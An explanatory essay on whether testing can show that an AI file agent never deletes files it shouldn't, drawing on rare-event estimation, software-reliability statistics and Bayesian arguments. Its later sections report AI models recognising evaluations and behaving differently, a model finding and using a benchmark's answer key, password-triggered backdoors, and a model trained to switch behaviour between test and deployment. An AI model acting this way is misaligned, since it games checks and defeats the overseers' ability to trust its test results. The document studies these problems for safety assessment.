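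Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a model would give a particular token the highest score as the next token. Wu and Hilton ran about four billion random inputs to find tokens whose true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, random sampling would on average find less than one example of even the most common of these tokens.

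One approach was importance sampling, which picks inputs that are more likely to produce the token and then corrects the estimate for that bias. Suppose a certain word appears in one context in a billion, and the file agent deletes an outside file in 20% of the contexts that contain it. A tester who puts the word into half of 1,000 contexts should see about 100 deletions. The word is 500 million times more common in the test than in actual use, so each deletion counts as 2 × 10⁻⁹ of a failure. The estimate is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ / 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the true probability. Random sampling would find about one failure in every five billion runs.

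The other approach, activation extrapolation, measures the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the token. One version splits the model's final internal state into two parts and assumes that they vary independently, which is an instance of the presumption of independence. It can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial states. The method doesn't need to find an input that produces the token.

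Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. This result is disappointing for heuristic arguments, but the test suited importance sampling because the rare tokens came from inputs that a search could find. If the agent deletes the thesis only when it reads a 40-character password, a search will almost certainly miss the password. The importance-sampling estimate will then be zero or far too low, but a good analysis of the network might still detect the password check.

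Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the loss penalizes underestimating a danger more than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that this loss is undefined when a method returns zero, as random sampling usually does. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates to avoid this, but the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not know for a real model.

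The 2026 paper also breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the file agent, a tester could score each context by how close the model comes to choosing the forbidden command. They would keep the top 10% of contexts, generate variations that score at least as high, keep the top 10% of those, and continue. If the tenth cut reaches the contexts where the agent issues the command, the estimated probability is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. With 1,000 contexts at each stage, this takes about 10,000 contexts, plus the computation needed to generate variations. As with importance sampling, the tester needs some way to move toward the failure. If a password triggers the command and a nearly correct password has no effect on the score, the scores can't guide the tester to the correct one.

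### From a tiny estimate to no failure at all

An estimated deletion probability of 10⁻²⁰ would strongly support a claim that deletions are rare, but it counts against the claim that no context leads to one. If all 10^5,000,000 full-length contexts are equally likely and a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of them lead to a deletion, that is about 10^4,999,980 contexts. The expected number of failing contexts is below one only if the probability is below 10^−5,000,000.

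Goldbach's conjecture avoids this problem because larger even numbers can generally be written as the sum of two primes in more ways. But each extra token multiplies the number of possible contexts by 100,000, so the failure probability of a typical context would have to fall by more than that factor with each token to keep the expected number of failures finite as contexts grow. Nothing about an ordinary language model suggests that it falls that fast. If no context makes the agent delete an outside file, the reason is almost certainly structural, such as a decoder that can't produce the command.

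ARC has tried to make this last inference precise. In 2025 Neyman proposed a "computational no-coincidence conjecture" about reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. The question is whether any input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. With n = 20 there are 2⁴⁰ such inputs, and a random output ends in 20 zeros about once in 2²⁰, so a random circuit should have about a million matches. The chance that it has none is roughly e^(−1,000,000).

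The conjecture is that every circuit without a match has some feature that explains why it has none, and that a fairly short text can describe this feature in a way that a fast program can check. For 99% of random circuits, the program would reject every text. The text need not prove that there is no match, so it could be much shorter than a proof. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even if it is true and such a text exists, the developer might not be able to find it.

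## What a run of passed tests shows, and the probability of perfection

A developer who can't explain why no context would lead the agent to delete an outside file can still run it many times and count the deletions. Suppose the agent completes a million tasks of the kind users set and never deletes an outside file. Engineers who certify reactors and aircraft have studied what such a record shows about the failure probability per use, the chance that a randomly chosen real use ends in failure.

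### How many passes a bound requires

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). The upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n. At 99% confidence it is roughly 4.6/n.

A million passes therefore give 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than three uses per million, which still allows up to 3,000 deletions in a billion uses.

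*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real test of this kind. A utility company offered to show that the software for shutting down a nuclear reactor would fail in at most one demand per thousand. The requirement was modest because a simpler system without software backed it up. Since 0.999^4,603 is just under 0.01, 4,603 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence. The plan was to run 5,000.

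The 99% means that software with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the software meets the requirement. Calculating that probability requires a prior. With a uniform prior over failure rates, 4,602 passes make it 99% probable that the rate is below 0.001, so in this case the two approaches nearly agree.

If the software fails during the test, the developer will want to fix the fault and start again. But if the failure rate stays at one in a thousand demands despite the fixes, the software has a 1% chance of passing each time and will eventually pass. Littlewood and Wright propose counting the earlier failures, as if the fix had changed nothing. The software then needs 6,635 demands in total if it has failed once, and 8,402 if it has failed twice. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software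 has to pass 5,635 more.

They acknowledge that a more cautious rule is possible, because a repair may introduce a new and worse fault. This is a serious problem for the file agent if the repair is further training, which can change the model's commands in contexts unrelated to the original failure.

### Surviving as long again

A bound on the failure rate is a poor guide to how long a system will run without failing. After 4,602 passes there is still a 1% chance that the rate is between 0.001 and 1, and Littlewood and Wright warn against treating the rate as exactly 0.001. With the uniform prior, a system that has passed 4,602 tests has a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 demands without failing, but only an 82% chance of getting through the next 1,000.

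For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a simple formula. If an observer begins with no idea of the failure rate and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so the system has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it has already been tested. Laplace's rule gives the same odds when counting separate uses instead of hours. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years on one machine.

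A more favourable prior can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, the developer wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. Passing that test is enough only if the developer more or less believed in those odds beforehand.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a popular remedy, which is to have separate teams write versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. The remedy depends on the versions failing independently, and they argued that experiments can't establish this independence at such low failure rates.

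Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that engineers debugged as they tested it. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

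In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that computers had become fast and cheap enough to make very long simulated tests feasible. The developer of the file agent can also run thousands of copies at once. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the testing software detects every failure and whether the tests resemble actual use.

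### Whether the tests resemble actual use

All of these figures depend on the tests being drawn from the operational profile, the distribution of contexts in actual use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, require each test case to be exactly as probable in testing as in real operation. For the reactor, both sides accepted that a simulator could produce representative demands. Nobody has such a simulator for the file agent, whose users keep finding new things to do with it.

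A small mismatch between the tests and actual use weakens the bound by a limited amount. If no context is more than r times as common in actual use as in the tests, the failure probability in actual use is at most r times that in the tests. With r = 100, a million passes give an upper bound on the failure probability in actual use of three in 10,000 instead of three in a million, which allows 300,000 deletions in a billion uses.

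But if the tests leave out some kind of context altogether, such as email from strangers, no such r exists and the passes give no bound.

### Claiming perfection instead of a tiny failure rate

Suppose we want a 90% chance that a system never fails during its lifetime of T uses, and want to show this by testing alone. The failure probability can be at most about 0.105/T, and a bound that low at 95% confidence takes about 28 × T passes. The first three lifetimes in this table come from Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*:

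| System | Uses in its lifetime | Highest acceptable failure probability | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 0.0018 | 1,700 |
| Flight-critical software, 400 airliners for 30 years | 3.6 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| Critical software in a million cars for 10 years | 3 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 85 billion |
| File agent, a million users | 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 28 billion |

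Testing is feasible for the reactor because it will probably need shutting down only twice a year. For the cars and the file agent, the developer would have to test each system for 28 times as long as all its users combined will ever use it.

Bertolino and Strigini suggest asking for the probability of perfection instead. This is the probability that a system will never fail, however long it is used in a stated environment. It enters the lifetime calculation as follows:

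P(no failure in T uses) = P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(no failure in T uses, given imperfect).

The first term doesn't depend on T, so if the probability of perfection is 90%, the chance of a lifetime without failure is at least 90%, whether the lifetime is 60 uses or 3 billion. Like a failure rate of exactly zero, perfection is slightly weaker than the universal claim, because it covers only contexts that come up in the stated environment.

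Engineers also find claims of perfection easier to support. According to *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018), someone who claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ seems to concede that the software has faults, perhaps because it is complicated, and must then convince people that those faults almost never cause a failure. A claim of perfection can rest on evidence that the design is simple enough for its designers to have got it right. Bertolino and Strigini add that, in their experience, people who approve life-critical software think of an extra check as making dangerous faults less likely to exist, rather than as lowering a failure rate.

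Bertolino and Strigini thought a probability of perfection above 90% was plausible in two cases. One is a very simple, thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. The other is a claim about one kind of failure that a proof or a rigorous check has ruled out. The file agent's permission check could qualify on both grounds, but its language model qualifies on neither. Salako and Zhao allow for perfection in a simple reactor protection system but not in a self-driving car, because the car relies on machine learning. They assume that the car's probability of a fatal event is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

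Testing is still useful when the probability of perfection is high, because that probability doesn't indicate how badly the system will behave if it is imperfect. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket contained a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a single realistic test would have revealed a problem of this kind.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how to combine a complicated component with a simple one that may be perfect. Suppose the model attempts an outside deletion in one use per thousand, and the permission check has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect check never stops an attempt, the probability that a random use ends in an outside deletion is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

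We usually can't multiply the failure probabilities of two components, because a context that is difficult for one may be difficult for the other. Here we can, because whether the check is perfect doesn't depend on the context. But the product is an average over the developer's uncertainty. The actual agent either never deletes an outside file or may do so as often as once in a thousand uses. Over a billion uses, the chance of no deletion is therefore about 99%, which is the probability that the check is perfect.

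### The record of earlier systems

The 99% figure needs a basis. Zhao and colleagues treat developing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that the same process could have produced for the same problem. The probability of perfection is then the share of those programs that are perfect, with each program weighted by how likely the process is to produce it. Programs that the process produced earlier are evidence about that share.

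A complication is that nobody knows which earlier products were perfect. We know only that they have run for a long time without failing. In a simplified example, Zhao and colleagues suppose that a share θ of the systems are perfect and that every other system fails with the same known probability π. If k earlier systems each passed n tests, the probability of this record is

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)^n)^k.

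They then consider an assessor who begins with a 5% doubt that θ is at least 0.9 and a 10% doubt that it is at least 0.99. The doubts after each record below are the largest that any prior consistent with those two figures can produce:

| Earlier systems | Passes by each | Failure probability if imperfect | Doubt that θ is at least 0.9 | Doubt that θ is at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5% | 10% |
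| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Testing each system a hundred times longer makes no visible difference, because 10,000 tests would already have exposed almost any imperfect system. Using 50 systems instead of ten helps much more. In the last row, the record provides almost no evidence of perfection, because a system that fails once in a million uses will usually pass 10,000 tests. Zhao and colleagues call the example unrealistic and doubt that very many earlier products will be available in practice.

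The record must also come from similar systems, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software. In 2011 they found it disappointing that the industry still didn't collect statistics on how well its methods worked, including how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The developer of a verified permission check needs those statistics.

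Language models have a discouraging record. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested. That record is the natural comparison if the developer claims that the model itself refuses to delete outside files in every context, and such a claim should start with a low probability. Access controls in other software are a better comparison if the developer claims that the operating system blocks the deletion whatever the model does. The developer can't choose the more favourable record without showing that the agent's safety depends on the permission check.

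### The worst prior that fits the evidence

The developer may be able to defend a probability of perfection without knowing how often the agent would fail if it were imperfect. Conservative Bayesian inference handles this case. The developer states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result.

Suppose the developer can defend a 50% probability of perfection and nothing else, and the agent then passes 1,000 tests. What is the worst-case chance that it survives another 1,000 uses? Let s be the chance that an imperfect agent passes 1,000 tests, so that its chance of passing 2,000 is s². Then

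P(next 1,000 succeed, given 1,000 passes) = (0.5 + 0.5s²)/(0.5 + 0.5s) = (1 + s²)/(1 + s).

The chance of survival equals 1 if s is 0, because the tests would have exposed an imperfect agent, and also if s is 1, because an imperfect agent would keep passing. It is lowest between these values. Setting the derivative to zero gives s² + 2s − 1 = 0, so s = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and the chance of survival is 2√2 − 2, or about 0.828.

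The corresponding agent fails about once in 1,135 uses, which is rare enough to give it a fair chance of passing the tests but frequent enough to make it dangerous soon afterwards. Spreading the probability over several failure rates can't make the result worse, because for a given average of s, the average of s² is smallest when all the probability is on one value.

The same method gives the worst case for other numbers of future uses:

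| Further uses after 1,000 passes | Worst-case chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.974 |
| 1,000 | 0.828 |
| 10,000 | 0.596 |
| 1 million | 0.502 |
| All future uses, without end | 0.5 |

Only the ratio of future uses to passes matters, so after a million passes, the worst-case chance of surviving another million uses is still 0.828. If the developer also spread the other 50% evenly over all failure rates, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 uses after 1,000 passes would be 0.9995. The increase from 0.828 comes entirely from the uniform prior, for which the developer has no evidence.

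### "Never" and "rarely enough"

The last row of the table is also the guaranteed probability of perfection after the tests, and it is no higher than it was before them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after n passes is

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p)^n),

where p is the failure probability of an imperfect agent. If p is one in a billion and n is 1,000, this comes to 0.50000025. A smaller p brings it closer still to 0.5. However many tests the agent passes, some possible p is so small that the tests tell us almost nothing, and the developer's stated beliefs don't rule it out. The passes may well raise the actual probability that the agent is perfect, but they don't raise the probability that the developer can guarantee.

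To do better, the developer has to put an upper limit on the probability that the agent fails very rarely. For example, suppose they can defend a 50% probability of perfection, a 10% probability that the agent fails in up to one use per thousand, and a 40% probability that it fails more often than that. After 10,000 passes, the probability of the last case is close to zero. The probability of perfection is then at least 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. Further passes can't raise this minimum, because an agent that fails rarely enough would almost certainly pass those tests too.

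The extra belief might come from knowing how the mechanism works. If a permission check compares folder names, most mistakes in it would show up quickly, and few would let through only one deletion in a trillion.

People who care only whether a system fails during its lifetime may not need to distinguish perfect from almost perfect. Some of the same researchers have studied "quasi-perfect" software, meaning software close enough to perfect for practical purposes. An agent that fails once in 10¹⁵ uses has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a billion uses, so its users could treat it as perfect. The distinction still matters if somebody can search for a context in which the agent fails.

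*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the survival problem for any number of stated beliefs and observed failures. It compares the uniform prior with the worst prior that matches the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate. For a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the uniform prior requires 4,602 passes and the worst-case prior requires 46,861. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 tests.

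A failure can also reduce the worst-case chance of surviving any future use to zero, even if the agent had passed a million tests. This happens when the developer has stated only a probability of perfection, because the failure disproves perfection and no remaining belief excludes a failure rate close to 1. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the evidence can't rule out the bad case. That is correct given those beliefs, but it suggests that the developer stated too few. Anyone who had watched an agent succeed a million times could reasonably have said, before the failure, that an imperfect version was unlikely to fail in nearly every use.

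### How passes can lower confidence

A further assumption is that the tests are independent. If they resemble one another too closely, a million passes may be little better evidence than one. For example, if the testing software builds every test folder from the same template and the agent handles that template correctly, the agent will pass every time, whatever it does in other folders.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens if an assessor slightly doubts that the tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − x, however many tests there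 are.

Three hypothetical assessors wanted to show that the failure probability was at most one in 10,000, and each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests. As the passes accumulated, their worst-case confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that this fall eventually happens if an assessor gives any nonzero probability to positive correlation and has a continuous prior over failure rates, which gives no weight to perfection.

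This sounds paradoxical, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the agent fails once in 100,000 uses, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the logging is broken and never records a deletion. A clean record of a million tests is then very suspicious, because a working log should show about ten deletions:

| Tests without a recorded deletion | Probability that the log works |
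|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 89% |
| 100,000 | 77% |
| 1 million | 0.04% |

With a working log, the clean record has a probability of e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. With a broken log it is certain.

Even a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound on the failure probability. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor who doesn't allow for the possibility that the system is perfect sees 100,000 passes. If the tests are independent, the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. If the assessor gives a probability of 0.35% to positive correlation between tests, the worst-case bound rises to 0.1.

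The possibility of perfection prevents the collapse, because a perfect system explains a long clean run as well as a broken test does. With a 70% probability of perfection and a 5% probability of positive correlation, the worst-case confidence in the bound rises towards 0.7/(0.7 + 0.05), or about 93%. More passes can't raise it above that limit, because they are equally likely under both remaining explanations. A few scattered failures could give an assessor more confidence in a low failure rate than none at all, because they show that the tests weren't all repeating the same result, though they would also refute the claim that the system never fails.

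An assessor can largely avoid these worst cases with good evidence that the tests are varied and the log works. For example, the developer could deliberately delete something during a test and see whether the log records it. It is harder to rule out that the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, which would make the tests unrepresentative.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

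Testing a language model can reveal more than a pass or a fail, because the model assigns a probability to every output. Suppose the model gives the forbidden command a probability of one in 100 million in some context. A tester who runs that context once will almost certainly record a pass, but can also add up the model's log-probabilities for the command's tokens to measure how likely the command was.

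In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues tried to predict what would happen when a model that had passed a small test received far more queries after release. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a given unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

The growth followed a regular pattern. If p is the highest probability among n queries, then −ln(−ln p) increases roughly in a straight line with ln n. In practice this means that each hundredfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of p by the same fraction. Suppose the highest probability of an outside deletion is 10⁻¹² among 100 contexts and 10⁻⁸ among 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again at each further step:

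| Contexts | Highest probability of an outside deletion |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹² (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ (measured) |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (forecast) |
| 100 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ (forecast) |

Even if none of 10,000 test contexts led to a deletion, the developer can therefore learn from them that the agent will probably meet much more dangerous contexts after release. By the 3/n rule, the 10,000 passes alone would have shown only that the average failure probability was below three in 10,000.

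Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. The last row of the table goes ten times further, so it deserves less trust. Researchers have since tested other methods for rare outputs, such as splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones, but these mostly estimate an average over contexts. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues are about the worst context, which is more relevant to a claim about every context.

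The forecast works only if the most dangerous contexts after release are more extreme versions of those in the test. It would therefore miss a deletion that only a password triggers, as importance sampling does. The test queries must also come from the same distribution as actual use. An attacker who tries a million contexts in an afternoon can trigger failures so rare that ordinary users might not see them for years, and one who searches selectively may need far fewer contexts.

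This method is better at undermining a claim of "never" than at supporting one. The forecast probability rises with the number of contexts and can never be exactly zero. If the highest probability climbs steeply, a developer has good reason to expect a deletion before one has happened. A slow climb is reassuring about the next million uses, but the forecast still assumes that a deletion is possible.

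## Hypotheses that pass every test and differ in deployment

Passed tests are evidence about actual use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about observed cases that differ systematically from unobserved ones.

A thing is grue if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and is also grue because it was examined before 2030. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second that it will be blue. Goodman's puzzle was to explain why hardly anybody believes the second.

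The hypothesis that the agent behaves well until use 738,291 and then deletes the thesis is of the same kind. A tester can refute it by running the agent that many times. The hypothesis that the agent deletes the thesis only when nobody is testing is much harder to refute.

### Never deletes, or never deletes in a test

Suppose every test of the file agent contains some sign that it is a test, such as a folder of files with the same creation date or a thesis made of placeholder text. The developer claims that the agent never deletes an outside file. A rival hypothesis, which we can call the test-dependent hypothesis, is that the agent deletes outside files in some contexts, but never in one that contains such a sign.

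Under both hypotheses, the system is certain to pass all n tests. The Bayes factor between them is therefore 1/1 = 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds for every n. A developer who initially thinks the claim is three times as probable as the rival will still think so after a billion passed tests.

The tests do eliminate ordinary faults. Suppose the developer gives 30% to "never deletes", 10% to the test-dependent hypothesis, and 60% to an agent that deletes an outside file in 1% of uses, tested or not:

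| Passes | Never deletes | Test-dependent | Fails in 1% of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 48% | 16% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 25% | 0.006% |
| 1 million | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The passes also make the test-dependent hypothesis more probable, because the system would pass under that hypothesis. If the claim has prior probability a and the test-dependent hypothesis has prior probability b, testing can't raise the claim's probability above a/(a + b). To reach 99.9%, the developer needs b to be less than about a/1000 before the first test.

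Actual use can separate the two hypotheses, but the observation that refutes the developer's claim is then the loss of somebody's thesis.

Some software behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and run the emissions controls fully only during them. The cars passed in the laboratory, and researchers noticed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed this behaviour, but the worry with an AI system is that training could produce something similar without anyone intending it.

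### When no test can tell two hypotheses apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the problem in general terms. An evaluation regime is a test procedure that can produce only a limited set of histories. Two hypotheses about a system are behaviourally equivalent under a regime if they give the same probability to every set of results that the regime could produce. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

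1. The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of histories.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include systems that can react to a signal correlated with testing.
3. Two of these hypotheses agree on every history the evaluator can observe and disagree on some other history.

No test within the regime can therefore distinguish those two hypotheses. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's actions. These are the same under both hypotheses, so each history has the same probability under both.

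The theorem's conclusion rests almost entirely on the third assumption, which already supposes that the indistinguishable pair exists. Santos-Grueiro says that the result is conditional and does not make testing useless. The theorem explains why more tests of the same kind won't help, since they leave all three assumptions in place, but it can't show that any real system satisfies the third.

A simulation in the same paper shows the effect. An agent must cross a grid that contains lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in the tests, but half of the deployment layouts have none. One policy always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs each, the first policy failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

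Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change. An agent can react to a test only to the extent that its context gives the test away. Let I be the mutual information between the context and the fact of being in a test. If half of all contexts are tests, I is zero when tests look exactly like actual use, and one bit when every context reveals which it is. The probability of any action then differs between tests and deployment by at most

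√(2I).

If I is 0.0002, an agent that never deletes an outside file in tests does so in at most 2% of actual uses. That might be enough for someone who can tolerate a few failures per hundred uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, I has to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³, and it is hard to see how a developer could show that their tests leak so little.

To show that a language model can contain a switch of this kind, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, to output one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On new prompts that kept the training wording of the announcements, it output the right label every time. When the announcements were reworded, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases.

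Santos-Grueiro takes this drop as a measure of how uncertain we should be about which policy is active. But much of the drop occurred because two-thirds of the outputs contained neither label. After 1,440 reworded announcements of deployment, the model produced the evaluation label 501 times and the deployment label once. A tester who varied the wording would therefore have seen that something was odd about this model, but would almost never have seen the behaviour specific to deployment.

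### Endlessly many interpretations

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a far broader conclusion, that nobody can know whether a model has learned a misaligned rule until it misbehaves. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. The first is to tell humans the truth. The second is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything anyone could have observed before that date fits both rules. (The date has passed, but the argument works with a later one.) There are endlessly many such rules, and Arvan holds that studying a model's internals can't exclude them, because that also gives researchers only finite evidence.

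The argument also seems to undermine confidence in well-tested physical laws. The forum question *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* applies a version of it to gravity. Past observations fit infinitely many theories on which gravity stops working in some future year, and only one on which it never does. The questioner trusts the simplest theory of nature but not the simplest theory of a language model, because a learning algorithm can have complicated effects that its programmers never intended.

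That distinction is fair, but it makes the dispute one about prior probabilities, which the number of rival rules doesn't determine. A developer could give 0.5% to the first misaligned rule on an endless list, 0.25% to the second, 0.125% to the third and so on, for a total of only 1%. Another developer could just as consistently assign probabilities that total 99%.

One person who answered the question agreed that no system can stay aligned forever, but thought the failure might be billions of years away. This answer gives up the claim that a system will never fail, but keeps the claim that it won't fail within a lifetime. Another commenter pointed out that engineers have tools besides tests. In 1994, recalling a processor that divided some numbers wrongly cost Intel $475 million. Nobody can test every division, so the company turned to formal verification, and the commenter says it has avoided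 another major recall for a design mistake since then.

Arvan also treats a model as though we could only observe its behaviour. But the developer of the file agent has the weights and the decoder, so what the agent would do in untested contexts is a mathematical question. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers can gain the understanding that safety requires by looking for the mechanisms inside trained systems. They may be too hopeful about what is feasible, but knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour gives us a reason to expect it in new cases, which a list of past outputs does not.

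Testers can also check for a rule that depends on the date. A model with fixed weights has no clock and learns the date only from its context, so a tester can write "1 January 2031" into the context and see what happens. Rules are more of a problem when a tester can't stage their condition. For example, it is hard to convince a capable model that it has taken over the world, and a tester can't guess a long password that triggers the behaviour. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient tester will find by trying inputs.

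### How often models recognise tests

An agent that behaves differently when tested has to detect signs of a test, and current models often can. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, collect more recent figures from the AI company Anthropic:

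| Evidence | Where | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 mentions that it may be in an evaluation | one alignment evaluation | about 9% of transcripts |
| Internal representations consistent with recognising an evaluation | SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | about 26% of problems |
| The same | an evaluation of destructive coding | 16% |
| The same | real conversations whose users had agreed to share them | under 1% |

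Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests considerably more often than they mention it. That is plausible, but the 9% and the 26% come from different evaluations, so the gap may partly reflect how obvious each test was. The comparison with real conversations is more informative, because the same method gave a much lower figure for real conversations.

In March 2026 Anthropic described a case in which recognizing a test clearly changed the result. Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was probably in a benchmark. It then worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

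A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Checking whether recognition affects behaviour requires experiments that change the recognition and leave the task alone. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe such experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, covert misbehaviour became more common, and when they inserted reasoning about being in an evaluation, it became rarer. OpenAI's training against scheming had made covert behaviour less frequent but had also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the measured improvement may exist only in tests.

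An average score can't reveal such a gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One behaves well in every test context and in no deployment context, and the other behaves well half the time in both. If the evaluator averages over equal numbers of test and deployment contexts, both models score 50%. The remedy is to give a model the same task in both contexts and report the difference.

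The difference matters most when a developer claims that some behaviour stays below a limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If other evidence indicates that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%. Claims that a model can do something are safer. If an agent makes a deletion in a test, this still refutes the claim that it never does so, whether or not it recognised the test.

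*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures both how well a model recognises evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. A developer can use the second measurement to find the tests that models can easily recognise.

### What imperfect recognition does to the Bayes factor

The Bayes factor of exactly 1 requires an agent that never mistakes a test for real use. Suppose instead that it makes this mistake in a share m of tests, and that it deletes an outside file in a share d of the contexts it takes to be real. Each test then exposes it with probability md, and n passes favour "never deletes" by a factor of

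1/(1 − md)^n.

If the agent deletes a file in one in 1,000 of the contexts it takes to be real, 10,000 passes give the following results:

| Share of tests mistaken for real use | Bayes factor for "never deletes" |
|---|---|
| 74% | about 1,600 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 1.1 |
| None | 1 |

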